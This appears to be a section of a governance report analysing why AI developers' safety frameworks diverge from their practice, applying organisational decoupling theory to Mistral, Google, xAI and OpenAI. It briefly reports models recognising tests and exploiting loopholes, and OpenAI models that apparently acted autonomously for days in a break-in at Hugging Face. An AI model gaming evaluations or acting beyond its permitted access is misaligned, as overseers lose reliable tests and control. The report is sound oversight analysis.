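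Dean Ball, an analyst who advised on *Trust but Verify* and later joined OpenAI, has defended SB 53's lack of detail by arguing that the technology is changing too fast for legislators to know what the best standards are. If so, fixed rules could soon oblige companies to run outdated tests. But a legislature could let each company choose its own thresholds and actions while requiring it to state an action for every threshold and publish a rating for every category. Under such a law, OpenAI's missing tiers would have been a clear violation, and its promise to keep risks "acceptable" would not have been enough.

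Congress may act before the states try this. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. A power to block releases would be far stronger than a $1 million fine. But if the final law overrode SB 53 without a similar duty to publish and follow a framework, outsiders would lose the legal text they now use to check what companies do.

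## Working out why a gap exists

A company that appears to break a safety promise may never have meant to keep it, but other explanations are possible. It may have lacked the staff or a workable method, given in to competition, read the promise differently from its critics, learned by trial and error, kept its compliance secret for security, or changed so much that the promise no longer fits. The right remedy depends on the reason. A fine may change the behaviour of a company that was pretending, but it won't help a company that promised a test nobody knows how to build.

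### Seven explanations

The Seoul commitments made ceremonial adoption easy, because signing brought praise from governments and no official checks. In *Do Policymakers Mean What They Say?*, Ramoglou, Jayasekera and Soobaroyen (2024) question decoupling theory's usual assumption that policymakers are sincere, and raise the possibility that the pressure on organisations is itself symbolic. If that was true at Seoul, the governments may have wanted little more than signatures, and a company that signed and did nothing may have understood this.

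A developer may sincerely intend to follow its framework but be unable to. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites research showing that even leading companies with frameworks often have no system for connecting real incidents to their safety documents. More staff could build such a system, but hiring alone will not produce a test that models cannot recognise.

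A company can also make a promise sincerely and later find it too hard to keep. If a rival is about to release a similar model, the company may lose customers by delaying its own without making anyone safer. Ethics staff described this conflict with product launches to Ali and colleagues, and Karnofsky felt a related pressure at Anthropic to find that models were below the thresholds.

Critics sometimes see a breach because they mistake a description for a promise. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) distinguishes what OpenAI claims in its framework from what it commits to doing. On that reading, OpenAI could comply with the framework and still disappoint most people who had read it.

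Trial and error could plausibly explain a gap, because the early frameworks were partly guesses and a company might depart from a bad rule while looking for something better. But such departures can become habits. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026), which looks for a common pattern in three technological disasters, argues that a company can complete every safety process and still drift towards failure without negligence or malice.

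Companies may keep good work secret for security reasons, such as how they protect model weights, so a gap that outsiders see may not exist inside the company. A gap may also exist because a company changed its business, as Inflection did.

### Faking it and muddling through

In *Faking It or Muddling Through?* (2012), Crilly, Zollo and Hansen tried to separate deliberate gaps from accidental ones. They studied 17 multinational corporations in seven industries, all with social responsibility policies. They matched each company that carried out its policies consistently with one or two similar companies that did not. Between late 2005 and early 2007 they interviewed 169 executives and 190 outsiders, including campaigners, regulators and investors.

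The companies' documents did not distinguish the two groups. All 17 companies had a code of ethics and a mission statement that mentioned benefits to society, and all published reports on their conduct. Sixteen had joined the UN Global Compact, and the one that hadn't joined was among the best at carrying out its policies. Crilly and colleagues therefore looked at whether companies set targets, judged managers by them and used them in ordinary decisions.

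They then compared the companies on four conditions: how easily a company could hide its conduct, whether outsiders agreed on what it should do, whether its managers agreed, and whether those managers saw the policy as a business opportunity or as a way to reduce risk and cost. To measure the first, they compared outsiders' ratings with those of an agency that had better information. Outsiders consistently overrated banks and food companies.

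Three companies were faking it. Outsiders could not easily see what these companies did, and their managers saw the policy mainly as a way to reduce risk. In all three, the unit responsible for the policy was part of communications or corporate relations. Individuals could still be sincere. At one extractive company, the executive in charge of compliance wanted colleagues to take safety and the environment more seriously, but said such concerns were "out of scope" because only the financial result counted.

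Three other companies were muddling through. They worked in chemicals and high technology, where outsiders could check their conduct fairly well, so concealment does not explain the gap. Their managers disagreed about what the policy required, outsiders made conflicting demands, and head office left much of the work to regional or business units. A campaigner who had visited one company's factories in China thought head office itself did not know enough about conditions there.

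Two food companies could both easily hide what they did, but only one faked compliance. The other carried out its policies because its managers thought this would bring opportunities, such as attracting good staff. AI developers are also hard to observe from outside. If the same pattern holds for them, whether a company's managers think safety is good for business will be a better guide to its intentions than how secretive it is.

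By the method's own measure, the two patterns accounted for only 58% of the decoupling in the sample, and each rests on three companies. The study also covered a short period, so it cannot establish causes. One bank adopted its policy only in 2004 and had a mediocre record at the time of the interviews, but later ratings suggested it had improved. Anyone who judged it in 2006 could have thought the policy was a pretence when the bank was only slow to start.

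### Rules for things that are hard to see

*Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields* (Wijen, 2014) is a theoretical paper on why well-meaning organisations often fail to comply, with voluntary environmental and social standards as its examples. In an opaque field, people struggle to see what organisations do, what effect it has and which practices work. Some organisations then overlook what matters or copy the wrong practice. Others take advantage of the fact that nobody can see what they do.

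Wijen's remedies are precise and uniform rules, strong incentives with real checks, and training in good practice. These improve compliance but can defeat the purpose of the standard. For example, Fairtrade bans child labour, but some small farmers said the ban could reduce family income and so make it harder to send children to school. Similarly, a government that required every AI developer to run the same biology test could easily tell who had complied, but companies might keep running the test after models had learned to recognise it.

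Wijen suggests reducing this conflict by considering a rule's side effects before imposing it, persuading organisations to adopt the goal as their own, and combining a few universal principles with rules for particular settings. These suggestions are unproven. *Issue opacity and sustainability standard effectiveness*, a later theoretical paper, reports mixed evidence on whether sustainability standards work and predicts that rigid ones will suit issues that are easy to understand. Catastrophic risk from AI is hard to understand, but some of the duties in a framework, such as publishing a document by a certain date, are simple enough for a rigid rule.

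### What each explanation predicts

Crilly and colleagues provide some evidence for the entries on staffing and on what managers want. The other entries follow from the logic of each explanation, and nobody has tested them on AI developers.

| Explanation | Timing | Budget | Staffing | Response to exposure | When compliance is cheap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceremonial adoption | Policy appears when governments are watching; practice does not follow | Money for publicity, little for tests | Safety unit belongs to communications or has no power | New statements, same conduct | Complies only if somebody will notice |
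| Lack of staff or method | Late even when no launch is near; improves with experience | Too small, or unable to buy a method that does not exist | Few specialists, with too much work | Admits the problem and asks for time or help | Complies |
| Competitive pressure | Lapses cluster around launches | Adequate until a launch is at stake | Capable team that cannot delay a release | Catches up after the launch | Complies |
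| Ambiguous wording | Dispute begins when the clause first matters | Pays for what its own reading requires | Staff can show that they already used that reading | Clarifies the text and then follows it | Satisfies both readings |
| Trial and error | Lapses come early and become rarer | Shifts towards what works | Teams try different methods and compare them | Explains what it learned | Complies, unless the rule is harmful |
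| Secrecy for security | Constant silence, unrelated to launches | Large but undisclosed | Strong security team | Offers private access to a regulator or auditor | Publishes whatever is harmless |
| Promise no longer fits | Gap opens after the business changes | Falls as frontier work ends | The relevant staff have left | Says that the promise no longer applies | Publishes a short notice |

The last column is often the most useful, because six of the seven explanations predict that a company will do something when it takes almost no money or effort. Outsiders can also see dates and responses to criticism, but they can rarely see budgets or staffing, which would best distinguish a lack of resources from competitive pressure. Several explanations may be true of one company, and a single lapse seldom rules out more than a few of them.

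### Mistral's missing framework

By June 2026, Mistral had still not published the safety framework it had promised. Even Magic, a small start-up, wrote one, so a lack of staff or method is a poor explanation. Security concerns are also a poor explanation, since twelve other companies published their frameworks. Ambiguity is unlikely to be the reason because the promise had a clear deadline. Mistral also still builds large models, so the promise still applies to it.

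Competition could explain why a company would be reluctant to promise anything that might delay a release, but such a company could have published a weak framework, as others did. Mistral responded to its low grade by defending open models, but this does not explain why it signed the commitments and then neither published a framework nor withdrew.

Ceremonial adoption, in which a company signs without intending to comply, fits best. The main alternative is that Mistral really did change its mind, or developed an internal disagreement, after signing. One can be very confident that Mistral broke the promise, fairly confident that inability was not the reason, and only moderately confident that it never intended to comply. Correspondence from before the signing, or an abandoned draft of a framework, could change the last judgement.

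### The late card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google took 34 days to publish detailed results for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It had plenty of staff and had published a framework the previous year, so it is unlikely that Google was generally unable to comply. The delay followed a launch, as we would expect if competitive pressure were the cause, and Google published more once the model was out. Google also interpreted its duties as not yet requiring a model card for an "experimental" release.

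Neither explanation accounts for Google's silence about its outside testers until August, since naming them earlier would have delayed nothing. Confidentiality agreements might have prevented Google from naming them, or Google may have given the promise a low priority. The silence is therefore some evidence that Google adopted at least that part of its commitments ceremonially.

Competitive pressure is the best explanation for the late card, though it warrants moderate confidence at most. The date Google finished each test would be the decisive evidence. If Google had complete results on launch day, it chose to delay publication; otherwise, it launched before the safety work was ready, which is more serious.

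xAI's delay of 42 days over Grok 4 looks similar but may have a different cause. xAI dated the card and its first complete framework the same day, and both were late. This is what one would expect from a company working through a backlog with too few people, although it would also fit a company that acted only after criticism.

### The disputed safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

The rule on misalignment safeguards was worded unclearly. OpenAI interpreted it as covering only models with long-range autonomy, and disclosed that interpretation before the Midas Project complained. The unclear wording and the early disclosure both support ambiguity as an explanation for the gap. But OpenAI had known the wording for ten months, and it chose the less demanding interpretation.

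The July break-in at Hugging Face partly tested whether OpenAI's reading was the real reason it omitted the safeguards. If it was, models that did have long-range autonomy should have had them. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, reported that the models involved had apparently worked independently for days. Tyler Johnson, the founder of the Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were. OpenAI promised a technical report but did not answer specific questions about whether the models had reached the critical threshold.

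The test is imperfect. OpenAI could say that the break-in itself revealed the models' autonomy, or that a test environment is not the "large-scale internal deployment" the rule covers. Johnson also conceded that the critical threshold was vague, because it refers to exploits "of all severity levels" and these exploits may not have qualified.

In August, OpenAI slowed its research and added expensive monitoring. This is evidence that its framework is not just for show, since a company that cared only about appearances would have looked for something cheaper. We can be highly confident that the wording of the rule was ambiguous, but not that the ambiguity caused the gap. A lack of good tests for autonomy, pressure to release the model and a convenient reading of the rule could all have contributed, and the public evidence does not show which mattered most.

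### Whether decoupling can explain any outcome

Theorists can use "decoupling" for a company breaking its promise and "means-ends decoupling" for a company keeping its promise while the danger remains. In *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?*, Haack and Schoeneborn (2014) object to stretching the word to cover the second case. They argue that a policy that exists only on paper raises questions about legitimacy, while an ineffective policy raises technical questions about what works, and that using one label for both confuses researchers.

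Wijen (2015, *Coupling, Not Decoupling, Should Be Institutional Theory’s Mantra*) agrees that researchers should not apply the theory to everything, but defends the wider use because it helps with practical problems. The wider use does little harm as long as nobody treats evidence for one kind of gap as evidence for the other. For example, proof that a company skipped a test does not show that the test was useless, or vice versa.

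Haack and Schoeneborn's complaint is about the label "decoupling". A more damaging objection is that the term describes a gap without explaining it. An explanation has to name a particular cause, such as a wish for legitimacy, and predict something that rival explanations do not.

In a test of this kind, Zhu compared successive versions of companies' safety frameworks with the companies' own accounts of what had changed. The eight revisions that came with such an account together contained 392 material changes. Someone reading only the accounts could not fully identify 64% of those changes.

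Zhu considered two explanations, structural secrecy and decoupling. The sociologist Diane Vaughan used structural secrecy to explain the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Each person in a specialised organisation sees only part of what is happening, so the official account will leave things out, but there is no reason for the omissions to favour the organisation. Decoupling predicts that the omissions will favour it. The accounts failed to fully identify 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one.

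The difference supports decoupling, but it explains only some of the missing accounts. If companies had been as open about weakening their commitments as about strengthening them, about 97 of the 187 weakened commitments would still have lacked a full account, instead of 130. Specialisation or carelessness could explain most of those 97. Zhu infers no intent and notes that the people who write the accounts may simply be proud of the new measures. Language models did much of the coding, and no human checked it independently of Zhu, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

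### Whether exposure brings compliance

Nobody seems to have compared AI companies that critics exposed with similar companies that critics left alone. The evidence consists of individual cases, most of which have another possible explanation.

| What outsiders criticised | What the company did next | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| xAI's overdue framework and missing Grok 4 card | Dated both 20 August 2025 | xAI had already promised a framework |
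| Google's thin first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro | Published a fuller one 12 days later | Google had said more was coming |
| Google's failure to name outside testers | Named three after about four months | Nothing obvious |
| OpenAI's missing report on GPT-4.1 | Published some safety scores, but no card | OpenAI may have planned to publish them |
| Signatories without a framework after the Paris deadline | None published one by December 2025 | Not applicable |
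| OpenAI's internal safeguards in February 2026 | Introduced much stricter ones in August | The Hugging Face break-in |

At best, criticism led companies to produce a document or an answer. The largest change in conduct came after an accident. Exposure seems to work best on companies that already have something to publish, and it has had little effect on those that had produced nothing. Audits face similar resistance. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that were not implemented.

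Haack and Schoeneborn are more hopeful, because critics can hold a company to the public promises it makes in response to criticism, a process they call "moral entrapment". On this view, a gap between policy and practice may be a stage on the way to compliance. Wijen replies that some gaps will stay open because the companies and the people who write the standards want different things. Mistral's record is closer to Wijen's view, while OpenAI's promise to clarify its framework is closer to moral entrapment, since it gave critics something further to demand.

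Companies may also respond to exposure by promising less, and the weaker documents that Anthropic and OpenAI wrote for regulators are consistent with this. Zhu found that 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them elsewhere. But the share was 78% in the three revisions before California's law making frameworks enforceable took effect, and 72% in the five afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to settle the question, and companies may have weakened their promises for reasons unrelated to critics.

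Crilly and colleagues also warn that aggressive campaigning may lead companies to obey the letter of a rule and spend money on politics instead of changing what they do. They describe an extractive company that activists had targeted heavily. Its managers agreed on a narrow view of their responsibilities and spent little on carrying out the policy. The researchers tentatively suggest that the attacks had united the managers.

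Trackers can reduce the incentive to promise less by recording separately whether a company made no promise, broke one, or kept one. If making no promise always earns the lowest mark, a company can't improve its score by withdrawing a commitment. But the credit for making a promise has to be small, or companies will make promises they expect to break.
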